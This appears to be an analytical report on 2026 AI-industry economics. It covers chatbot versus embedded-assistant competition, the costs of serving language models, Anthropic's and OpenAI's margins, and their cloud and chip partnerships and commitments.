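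The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports Similarweb's finding that 95% of ChatGPT's users also use Google. Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search?* (2026) notes that this proportion had not changed since September 2025. Nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT has therefore probably seen Google's written answers, yet hundreds of millions of people have kept using ChatGPT or started to. The strong form of the second premise, that people give up the chatbot once they have an adequate alternative in front of them, has so far proved wrong. A weaker form, that they keep the chatbot but ask it fewer easy questions, could still be true.

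### Which companies pay for chatbots and models

The best evidence about businesses comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software to more than 50,000 American businesses (VentureBeat, 2026). Ramp tracks which of its customers pay each AI developer, for subscriptions or tokens. Anthropic first overtook OpenAI in April 2026, when 34.4% of businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI (Ramp, *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*). In October, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for AI of some kind (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

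The October percentages for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses pay for AI at all. At least 28.6% of businesses must therefore pay both companies, which is half of those that pay for AI. The same calculation gives a minimum of 8.6% for January, based on the figures in Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* of 19.5% for Anthropic, 35.9% for OpenAI and 46.8% overall. Comparisons between Ramp's releases need care. OpenAI's figure was 7.5 points higher in August than in April, yet Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) put its August gain at less than a tenth of a point, so a revision may account for part of the jump. Even so, many of Anthropic's new customers evidently kept paying OpenAI.

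That could change if companies look for savings. In a 2026 survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. An obvious way to save is to drop a second supplier, or any supplier whose work an office suite already covers.

Ramp's data would not clearly show the second kind of cut. The index leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software, according to *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026). Only 4.5% of businesses paid Google for AI in January, but every business plan for Google Workspace includes Gemini, so a company whose staff rely on Gemini in Gmail could appear to use no AI.

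The number of paying companies is also a poor guide to revenue. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. The median business spends $16.32 per employee a month, less than the price of one seat. An assistant in Word or Gmail might replace much of the light use at businesses like that with little effect on either developer's income.

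### Which uses an embedded assistant could take over

Chatterji and colleagues provide the most detailed account of what people do with ChatGPT. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Language models sorted one message from each by topic and purpose, so no researcher read any messages. The sample excludes business accounts, people under 18, logged-out users, and anyone who had opted out of sharing data for training. Most of these economists worked at OpenAI, which supplied the data.

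About 49% of messages to ChatGPT asked for information or advice, 40% asked it to produce something, and 11% expressed a thought or feeling without asking for anything. The table lists the main topics and the embedded assistant closest to each. The three largest shares come from United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

| Use | Share of messages | Closest embedded assistant |
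|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, including tutoring | 29% | AI Mode |
| Seeking information | 24% | AI Overviews |
| Writing | 24% | Copilot in Word and Outlook, Gemini in Docs and Gmail |
| Programming | 4.2% | GitHub Copilot |
| Relationships, personal reflection, games and role play | 2.3% | Meta AI in WhatsApp |

Seeking information is the chatbot use most exposed to competition from assistants built into search. Chatterji and colleagues call it a very close substitute for web search, because the answer should be the same for everyone, as with the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. A search page can show the answer before the person thinks of opening another app.

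Writing is also exposed, because an assistant built into the program where the text already sits saves the user copying and pasting. About two-thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to edit, translate, summarise or criticise text that the user supplies, and much of that text presumably starts in an email or a document. Requests of this kind make up about 16% of all messages. Adding information seeking brings the share of personal ChatGPT use that an embedded assistant could easily handle to roughly 40%. This estimate is generous, since some of the text comes from places with no built-in assistant, and some people will prefer ChatGPT's edits.

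Practical guidance is harder for search to take over from chatbots. A runner who wants a training plan has to explain their fitness, their schedule and an old knee injury, and then adjust the plan over several messages. AI Overviews are badly suited to this. AI Mode can hold such a conversation, but a person who opens it to do so is using it much like a chatbot. A chatbot that remembers the injury from a conversation last month also has an advantage.

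Information seeking, the use most exposed to competition from built-in assistants, has grown fastest so far. It rose from 14% to 24% of messages over about a year, while total messages on personal accounts rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion a day. The number of information-seeking messages therefore grew about tenfold while Google was introducing AI Overviews. The number of writing messages nearly quadrupled, even though their share fell from 36% to 24%, so the drop in share is not clear evidence that work moved into Word and Gmail.

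## What it costs to serve a chatbot

The displacement argument depends on incumbents paying less for computing power than OpenAI and Anthropic do, by enough to affect which products survive.

### The cost of a token

A company that runs a language model pays for its hardware by the hour, either as rent or as the cost of buying, housing and powering the chips. The amount of text it gets for the money depends on how fast the chips work and how often they have something to do:

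cost per token = hourly cost of the hardware ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × share of capacity in use)

Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour and produces up to 2,000 tokens a second, or 7.2 million an hour. At full load, a million tokens cost about $0.28. But people ask fewer questions at night than in the afternoon, and the company needs enough chips for its busiest hour. If it uses 40% of its capacity on average, a million tokens cost $0.69.

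These numbers are realistic for a medium-sized model. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) calculated the cost of serving several models on Nvidia's widely used H100 chip, at $2 an hour per chip. One of them, Meta's Llama 3 70B, has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. In the calculation, seven H100s together answer 136 requests at once, generating 107 tokens a second for each. That is about 52 million tokens an hour for $14, or $0.27 per million. GPT-4, a much larger OpenAI model from 2023, would cost $4.53 per million if outside reports about its design are right. These costs assume full load. Erdil estimates that speed increases by about 25% from one Nvidia generation to the next at the same cost per token.

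### Answering many requests at once

To produce one token, a chip has to move the model's parameters from its memory to its processors and then do about two calculations with each. Moving them takes far longer than the arithmetic, so a chip that serves one person spends nearly all of its time waiting for its own memory. Batching means handling many people's requests together, so that the chip moves the parameters once and produces a token for everybody. In Erdil's simplest case, a short conversation on a single chip:

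time per token = the larger of (bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory speed) and (2 × parameters × requests ÷ calculation speed)

The cost of a token is this time, multiplied by the price of the chip and divided by the number of requests. An H100 can move 3.3 trillion bytes and do about a thousand trillion calculations a second. For a small model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each, at $2 an hour, the formula gives these results:

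| Requests handled together | Time per token | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 milliseconds | $2.69 |
| 30 | 4.8 milliseconds | 9 cents |
| 300 | 4.8 milliseconds | 0.9 cents |
| 600 | 9.6 milliseconds | 0.9 cents |

Until a chip's batch reaches about 300 requests, adding another request costs almost nothing and makes nobody wait longer. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than reading from memory, so a larger batch makes everyone wait longer without saving any money, and the company does better to start a second chip.

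Real systems do not get close to 0.9 cents. In 2024 one of the fastest providers charged about 20 cents per million tokens for a model of this size. The provider also had to store people's conversations, pass data between chips and keep some capacity spare. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6, whereas the simple formula predicts a factor of six.

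Batching gives a large service an advantage over a small one, but the advantage stops growing at a few hundred simultaneous requests per group of chips. ChatGPT gets far more than that, so Google's larger audience does little by itself to make its tokens cheaper than OpenAI's. Google may find it easier to keep its chips busy at night, since it can use them for advertising systems, video processing and cloud customers' work, but OpenAI can also give idle chips to its researchers.

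### Paying for speed

A company can make answers arrive faster by splitting the model among more chips, so that each chip has fewer parameters to move. But the chips must exchange partial results several times for each of the model's many layers, and these exchanges take longer as more chips take part, so adding chips eventually makes answers slower.

Erdil estimates that GPT-4 could generate at most 106 tokens a second, using 460 chips to answer a single request. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $2,400 per million tokens. The setup that costs $4.53 per million tokens uses 100 chips to answer 213 requests at 61 tokens a second each. Customers pay a good deal for speed, though nobody would pay 500 times as much for less than double the speed. Erdil's cost model fits market prices best if doubling the speed makes a token worth about eight times as much.

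Some techniques increase speed without the extra cost. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that meet a statistical test. The test ensures that the output is as good as the large model's own. Erdil estimates that if the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens, Llama 3 70B runs about two-thirds faster at the same cost per token, and a model six times its size runs twice as fast.

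The trade-off between speed and cost matters for embedded assistants because people expect a search page to load almost instantly. Google has to use a small model or pay for speed when it writes a search overview, while an agent that works overnight can run on the slowest and cheapest settings.

### From a quick question to an agent's task

The price per token can be a misleading guide to the cost of a request, because some requests use far more tokens than others. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, mostly hidden from the user, before they reply. An agent works through many steps, and the model's input at each one includes the whole history of the task, including the instructions, opened files and results so far.

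Suppose it costs $5 to write a million tokens and $1 to read a million. Suppose also that an agent takes 50 steps, writing 500 tokens and receiving 1,500 new ones at each step. At the last step, it has to reread 98,000 tokens of history.

| Request | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quick question | Reads 500, writes 300 | 0.2 cents |
| Question that needs reasoning | Reads 500, writes 6,300 | 3.2 cents |
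| Agent task without caching | Reads 75,000 new tokens, rereads 2.45 million, writes 25,000 | $2.65 |
| Agent task with caching | The same | 45 cents |

Caching stores the model's calculations on earlier text so that the model does not have to repeat them at every step. The last row assumes that rereading then costs a tenth as much, in line with the discounts that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered for repeated input. But the stored calculations take up memory. By Erdil's formula, Llama 3 70B needs about a third of a megabyte for each token of a conversation. A history of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 33 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80, so long conversations leave room for fewer users in each batch.

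A search engine can store whole answers and reuse them. Thousands of people may type the same short question into Google on the same day, and one answer can serve them all. ChatGPT can reuse answers less often, because its answer may depend on what a person said earlier or on saved information about them.

Another way to save money is to send easy requests to a small model. A model router is software that chooses which model answers each request, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August 2025. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) proposes comparing models of different sizes by the expected cost of getting one correct answer. If attempts are independent, this is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. Suppose a small model costs 0.1 cents per attempt and a large one 2 cents. On an easy question that the small model gets right 95% of the time, a correct answer costs about 0.1 cents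 from the small model and at least 2 cents from the large one. On a hard question, the small model may be right 2% of the time and the large one 80%. A correct answer then costs 5 cents from the small model and 2.5 cents from the large one, not counting the cost of checking the small model's many wrong answers. In the paper's tests, small models were the cheapest for basic calculations, large ones for questions that need a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models for complex quantitative problems.

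Incumbents have a cost advantage on simple work. An assistant that rewrites emails or fixes spreadsheet formulas gets a narrow range of requests, and Microsoft can train a small model to handle them, as Nadella says it has for Excel. Apple and Google can also run small models on the phone itself, where the owner pays for the chip and the electricity. A general-purpose chatbot gets a much wider range of requests, so its developer needs a large model and a good router to decide when to use it.

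The table also suggests that most people cost little to serve. At these rates, someone who asks ChatGPT three quick questions a day would cost about 18 cents a month, and four-fifths of ChatGPT users asked fewer than that in Evans's figures. An office worker who gives an agent one task every working day would cost more than $9 a month.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend

The most useful figure in Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts for seeing what it costs to serve customers is the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. Anthropic's figures come from Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. OpenAI's come from shareholder documents that The Information obtained and 龙 (2026) reported in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*.

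| | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.28 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $2.4 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Gross margin | About 85% | 39% |
| Research | $9.7 billion for computing and infrastructure alone | $8.6 billion for research and development of all kinds |

Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue, and OpenAI about 61 cents. A small part of the gap comes from accounting, because Anthropic's revenue includes the cut that cloud providers keep when they sell Claude, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If half of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud providers that kept 30% of it, leaving their cut out of revenue would lower Anthropic's gross margin only from 85% to about 83%.

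The two companies also have different customers. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, so each additional token brings in money. In early 2026 OpenAI earned about 60% of its revenue from consumer subscriptions (张, 2026, *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*) and served hundreds of millions of people who paid nothing. OpenAI's margin is therefore the better guide to the economics of a consumer chatbot, although neither company's figures separate the chatbot from API sales.

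Anthropic's margin has risen sharply in a year. Its revenue was 14 times as high as in the first half of 2025, while the cost of serving customers was 2.35 times as high. Combined with its latest margin, these figures imply that Anthropic spent almost 90 cents per dollar of revenue on serving customers a year earlier. OpenAI's margin has changed much less. It was 33% in the first quarter of 2025, 42% for 2025 as a whole and 39% in the first quarter of 2026.

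Kahn also reports Anthropic's statement that it makes more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. That ratio does not match the first-half totals, which give $1.35 of revenue per dollar spent on serving and research together ($12.1 billion), or $6.78 per dollar spent on serving alone. Revenue was higher in the second quarter than in the first, at about $11.5 billion. But to reach two dollars in that quarter, Anthropic would have had to spend less on computing than in the first, which is unlikely for a company growing so fast. Anthropic probably defines computing spending more narrowly, so its ratio is of little use for comparing it with other companies.

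Both developers earn more from customers than they spend on serving them, so serving costs alone do not explain OpenAI's losses. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had $2.2 billion left after serving customers, but it spent $8.6 billion on research and development and made an operating loss of $9.3 billion. Its other costs, such as sales and administration, must have been about $2.9 billion. Without any research and development, OpenAI would still have lost about $0.7 billion, and its models would soon have fallen behind.

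More recent results reflect all operating costs, including research. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter and its adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109%. The adjusted loss of $10.9 billion excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). With that pay included, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for each dollar of revenue.

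Anthropic came much closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) connects the change to $5 billion that Anthropic spent on computing at short notice. A company that owns data centres can also run short of capacity, but it can move its own chips between uses before it has to rent any. Even so, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of the year at plus $3.9 billion, so in that period Anthropic paid for its research and had money left, even though it rents nearly all its computing.

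### The landlord's margin

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from companies that expect to profit from it. If the owner's gross margin is m, computing that costs the owner $1 rents for $1 ÷ (1 − m), or $1.67 at a 40% margin. Few figures for these margins are public. Erdil assumes that a third of a chip's advertised rent is markup, which would make the price $1.50. The largest customers probably pay less than the advertised rent because they rent in bulk and for years at a time.

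A 40% margin on rent would reduce OpenAI's gross margin much more than Anthropic's. If all of Anthropic's serving costs were rent at that margin, an owner could have done the same work for $1.44 billion instead of $2.4 billion, and Anthropic's gross margin would have been 91% instead of 85%. On the same assumption, OpenAI's would have been 63% instead of 39%. These are upper limits, because some of the cost of serving customers is not rent.

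On the same assumption, $3.9 billion of Anthropic's $9.7 billion research bill would have gone to the margins of the companies it rents computing from, four times as much as on serving. Google can train a model in its own data centres without paying those margins, and then use the same model in search, office software, the Gemini app and its cloud business.

Owning data centers does not guarantee a low cost per token, because that cost also depends on how much of the chips' capacity is used. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and produces 2,000 tokens a second at full capacity. If the rental price includes a 40% margin, the chip costs its owner $1.20 an hour. An owner that uses 40% of the chip's capacity pays about 42 cents per million tokens, while a developer that rents the chip and uses 70% pays about 40 cents. A developer that plans its capacity well can therefore make up for the margin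 it pays, but only against an owner that plans badly.

### Chips of their own

A data centre owner that uses Nvidia's chips still pays Nvidia's margin, which is higher than a landlord's. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's gross margin was 75%, so customers paid $4 for every $1 it spent on supplying them. This gives large buyers a strong reason to design their own chips.

Google has run its own chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), in its data centres since 2015. For these it pays Broadcom, which helps to develop them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, but not Nvidia. Amazon designs a chip called Trainium. Microsoft started later, announcing its first Maia chip in 2023 and a second in January 2026, which it said delivered 30% more performance per dollar than its newest existing hardware. Amazon and Microsoft also buy Nvidia's chips in large numbers.

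If an owner spends 60 cents of each dollar on Nvidia's chips, and an equally good chip of its own design costs half as much, its total cost falls from $1 to 70 cents. A tenant in a data centre full of Nvidia's chips pays $1.67 for the same work, 2.4 times the owner's new cost. The real advantage is smaller because designing a chip costs a great deal upfront and engineers have to rewrite software for it. Google can spread those costs over search, advertising, YouTube and its cloud customers.

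Some of the saving also reaches the developers, because Google and Amazon rent out their chips. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as on Nvidia's chips, and in October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million TPUs. Each supplier still takes a margin, but Anthropic can bargain over price because it can move work between the three kinds of chip.

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to take over parts of the chain. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it was designing chips with Broadcom. It planned to start installing them in the second half of 2026 and to have enough by the end of 2029 to use 10 gigawatts of power. The next month Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a company that builds and runs them. Kahn reports that Anthropic has made deals to lease chips in addition to its cloud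 contracts. A developer that leases chips directly can avoid part of the cloud provider's margin, but it takes on the provider's risk of having to pay for chips that customers aren't using.

### The rent an owner gives up

The comparison between $1 and $1.67 leaves out what the owner could earn by renting out the chip. If Google can rent a chip to a cloud customer for $1.67 an hour, it gives up that money whenever it uses the chip to write AI Overviews. Each hour therefore costs Google's shareholders $1.67, the same as it would cost OpenAI, although only $1 appears in Google's accounts. Google's cloud revenue is growing rapidly, which suggests that it has plenty of customers for its computers.

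The same reasoning applies to chip design. A TPU that does more work per dollar also earns more rent, so Google gives up more by keeping it for its own use. As long as customers will rent all the capacity Google can build, its low costs make it richer but don't reduce what it gives up by offering free answers. Google can still run an assistant at a price that no company renting its chips could match, but only by forgoing cloud profits, which is a form of cross-subsidy. The claims that incumbents can serve assistants more cheaply and that they can fund them from other income are therefore partly the same.

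A company that runs its chatbot on its own machines still saves the cost of finding, billing and supporting outside customers for them, and it can use capacity that nobody has rented for the night. In a shortage, it can also use its machines before anyone else does. Anthropic had to get its extra computing for the third quarter from outside suppliers, which were free to serve themselves first.

The advantage would grow if demand for AI fell. Unrented machines earn nothing, so an owner could run an assistant on them for little more than the cost of electricity. But a developer that has committed to pay for computing whether or not it uses it would be in much the same position, since each extra answer would add almost nothing to its bill. Both would have reason to cut prices, but the owner would be more likely to have other profits to rely on.

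### Cheaper answers, larger bills

All of these costs are falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest price at which any model reached a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents a question.

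How fast prices fall depends on the task and on how recently a model first reached a given score. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge a premium until others catch up. Other researchers' estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of between 10- and 1,000-fold a year, and another of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one.

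These figures are prices rather than costs, and a price can fall because chips and software have improved or because a developer has accepted a lower margin. OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% at the end of July 2026, according to 张, who warned that the cuts could reduce the company's gross margin. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the figures also don't describe an average customer's bill. They track the cheapest way to reach a fixed standard, but most people move to the newest model, which can cost as much as its predecessor did.

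Total spending keeps rising. A bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens in each task and the number of tasks. If the price falls 13-fold while tasks become ten times as long and people set twice as many of them, the bill rises by about half. Tasks are becoming both longer and more numerous. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled and cites an estimate that nearly two billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

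Developers also put much of their computing into the next model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI spent a total of $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts that Zitron (2026) obtained and reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Its revenue and losses for the third quarter of 2026 imply costs of about $23.5 billion for that quarter. Its forecast of future computing costs rose from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

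Falling prices make the cloud provider's margin less important for the simple questions that embedded assistants are best placed to take over. At the rates used earlier, a person who asks three quick questions a day costs 18 cents a month to serve, including about 7 cents for a 40% margin. For a billion such people, the margin totals roughly $0.9 billion a year, or about 2% of OpenAI's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Another 13-fold fall in cost would reduce that to less than $70 million. Google's cheaper computing saves far more on long agent tasks, where the margin is 18 cents per task, but developers increasingly charge for those by the amount of work done.

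## Dependence on partners for computing power, capital and sales

A developer that rents its computers pays the owner's profit margin and risks the owner demanding more later. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computers to OpenAI and Anthropic, and each has invested in at least one of the two developers. All three also sell outside developers' models to businesses through their cloud marketplaces.

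Each kind of dependence on partners creates a different risk. A developer that runs out of computing power cannot serve its customers, and one that runs out of capital has to slow its research or find another investor. If a developer loses a marketplace, it can still sell directly or through a competing cloud.

### When a partner can demand better terms

Even if two companies chose each other freely, once one of them has spent money that is useful only within the relationship, the other can threaten to leave unless it gets a better deal. Economists call this danger the hold-up problem, and Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian gave the classic account of it in 1978.

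Suppose two cloud providers each offer a developer the same capacity for $100 million a year. The developer picks one and spends $30 million adapting its software to that provider's chips. A year later, moving to the other provider would cost another $30 million. If the developer is planning only one year ahead, its current provider can charge up to $130 million before switching saves money. If the developer is planning three years ahead, the limit is $110 million a year.

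The developer can also exploit the provider. Suppose the provider builds a data centre for the developer, and the next-best customer would pay only $70 million a year for the space. Once the building is finished, the developer can demand to pay only slightly more than $70 million a year.

A long contract with agreed prices and minimum payments protects both the developer and the provider, but the provider may still decide how quickly to deliver new chips, who gets them first in a shortage, and which company's model its sales staff recommend. If the developer loses its own customers, it still owes the provider large minimum payments.

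When computing power is scarce, a provider can easily replace a developer, but the developer struggles to find another provider. In a glut, the provider has trouble finding a replacement. The market in 2026 was closer to a shortage. Rijo quotes Anthropic as saying that computing bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The price difference gives developers a good reason to sign long commitments, even risky ones.

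### Microsoft loses its exclusive rights to OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. Each company could use the other's dependence to demand better terms. OpenAI could not move to another cloud if Microsoft was slow to build data centres, and Microsoft was designing products around models that only OpenAI could supply. In January 2025 Microsoft reduced its exclusivity to a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could rent new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to provide it.

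Later that year OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company. The Japanese investor SoftBank could cut its funding sharply if OpenAI did not finish the change by the end of the year. OpenAI (2025) announced the terms in October. Microsoft would hold about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and give up its right of first refusal, while OpenAI would buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services.

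OpenAI needed the computing power anyway, so its $250 billion of orders were not simply a concession that Microsoft extracted for its consent, as in a textbook hold-up. Microsoft's stake was not simply a reward for agreeing either, since Microsoft would have held 32.5% without OpenAI's latest funding rounds.

OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft announced another set of terms on 27 April 2026.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
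|---|---|---|
| Sales through other clouds | Allowed for most products, but API products stay on Azure | Allowed for all products, though they normally appear on Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | To 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | To 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until AGI | The same percentage to 2030, up to a total cap |
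| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | No revenue share |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loosely defined term for AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. Some of Microsoft's rights lasted only until AGI was reached, so OpenAI could threaten to declare that it had reached it. The October agreement weakened this threat by requiring an independent panel to verify any declaration. Since April, OpenAI's payments have not depended on its technical progress.

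The April terms also make it cheaper for Microsoft to compete with ChatGPT. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models in its own products until 2032 and no longer pays OpenAI a share of the revenue, so it keeps more of what customers pay when Copilot uses an OpenAI model. It still has to pay to run the models, and it can't stop OpenAI from supplying its rivals.

### What the revenue share costs OpenAI

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published the revenue-share percentage or the cap. Quartz (2026) gives the rate as 20%, based on what a person with knowledge of the deal told CNBC. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* cites The Information for the $38 billion cap and adds an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion by the end of 2030. The rate and the cap both come from anonymous sources, though they fit the published terms.

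OpenAI's 20% share payments would reach the $38 billion cap once it had earned $190 billion in revenue. If the share applies to all of OpenAI's revenue and the cap counts only payments after April 2026, OpenAI would pay about $37 billion by the end of 2030 even if its quarterly revenue stayed at the third quarter's $10 billion. The cap would save it nothing in that case because the payments would stay below $38 billion.

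The estimated saving of $97 billion implies that OpenAI would otherwise have paid $135 billion, on revenue of $675 billion. That revenue averages about $145 billion a year, more than three and a half times the third-quarter rate. The cap would save OpenAI a great deal if the company grows as fast as its investors hope. Until OpenAI reaches the cap, a fifth of each additional dollar of revenue goes to a company that sells a competing assistant.

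### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences for PCs and Surface devices.

The $10 billion that Microsoft received from OpenAI was as much as OpenAI earned from all its customers in the same quarter. At the reported 20% rate, about $2 billion of this would be revenue share, and most of the rest was presumably for computing. If both companies record the payments at the same time, Microsoft received more than 40% of the roughly $23.5 billion that OpenAI spent in the quarter.

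*OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026) reports that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. This may have been about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, though that estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly the rest grew. At the end of June, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion, about half of the $11.9 billion Microsoft had paid into the company since 2019.

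Microsoft's future orders are even more concentrated. In January 2026, OpenAI accounted for 45%, or about $281 billion, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). If Microsoft's demands caused OpenAI to run out of money, Microsoft would lose its largest AI customer and much of the value of its shares.

Microsoft is also protecting itself by selling Anthropic's models and developing more of its own. David Berry, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, argued in Foley's article that Microsoft can choose the best models on the market, while OpenAI has to keep producing one of them to attract cloud providers. This advantage lets Microsoft replace OpenAI's models in Copilot within weeks, but it would need another enormous customer to replace OpenAI's $281 billion of orders for data-centre capacity.

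### Amazon invests in OpenAI

OpenAI used its new freedom to bring in Amazon, Microsoft's main cloud competitor. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI planned to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon became the only outside cloud provider allowed to sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI had already agreed in 2025 to run some of its services on Google's cloud.

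OpenAI still had to keep its API products on Azure at the time. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal, Foley reports, but it did not go to court. Its exclusive right was of little use if it didn't want to sue OpenAI, its largest AI customer, and two months later it accepted that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. OpenAI's total includes about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and about $138 billion with Amazon. The Amazon figure is what remains after subtracting Anthropic's part from Amazon's total. AIStockWire, a news feed for investors, counts contracts at face value, including maximum amounts that the buyer may never spend.

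At third-quarter revenue rates, OpenAI's contracts equal about 18 years of its sales, and Anthropic's about ten. OpenAI has not published the terms, so outsiders don't know how much of its total it could cancel. Its suppliers also face risk. Oracle's only contract on AIStockWire's list is its $300 billion deal with OpenAI, which is losing money.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing describes its contracts in much more detail. Kahn reports that in October 2026 the company had committed to spend at least $475 billion on cloud computing. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, together accounted for $389.9 billion of that. Smaller suppliers include Nscale and Lambda. By November, Anthropic's commitments, including leases and other purchases, came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

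The table uses the November figures for the three large clouds, from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the October figure for SpaceXAI.

| Supplier | Commitment | When Anthropic can leave | Competing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy | Gemini |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy | Nova |
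| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by mid-2033 | After a similar breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered | MAI |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion by 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | Grok |

Anthropic has committed to minimum spending with Google and Amazon, and must pay the difference if it uses less computing than that. For example, if it had promised to spend $12 billion over some period and used only $10 billion of computing, it would still owe the other $2 billion. The headline of Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*, comes from Anthropic's own description of the arrangement.

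Such contracts are valuable while demand grows. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing costs fell relative to revenue, from about twice revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, largely because sales grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already reserved. If sales fall, however, the same commitments take up a larger share of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue. If its revenue fell by a quarter and its computing bill stayed the same, that would rise to 78 cents.

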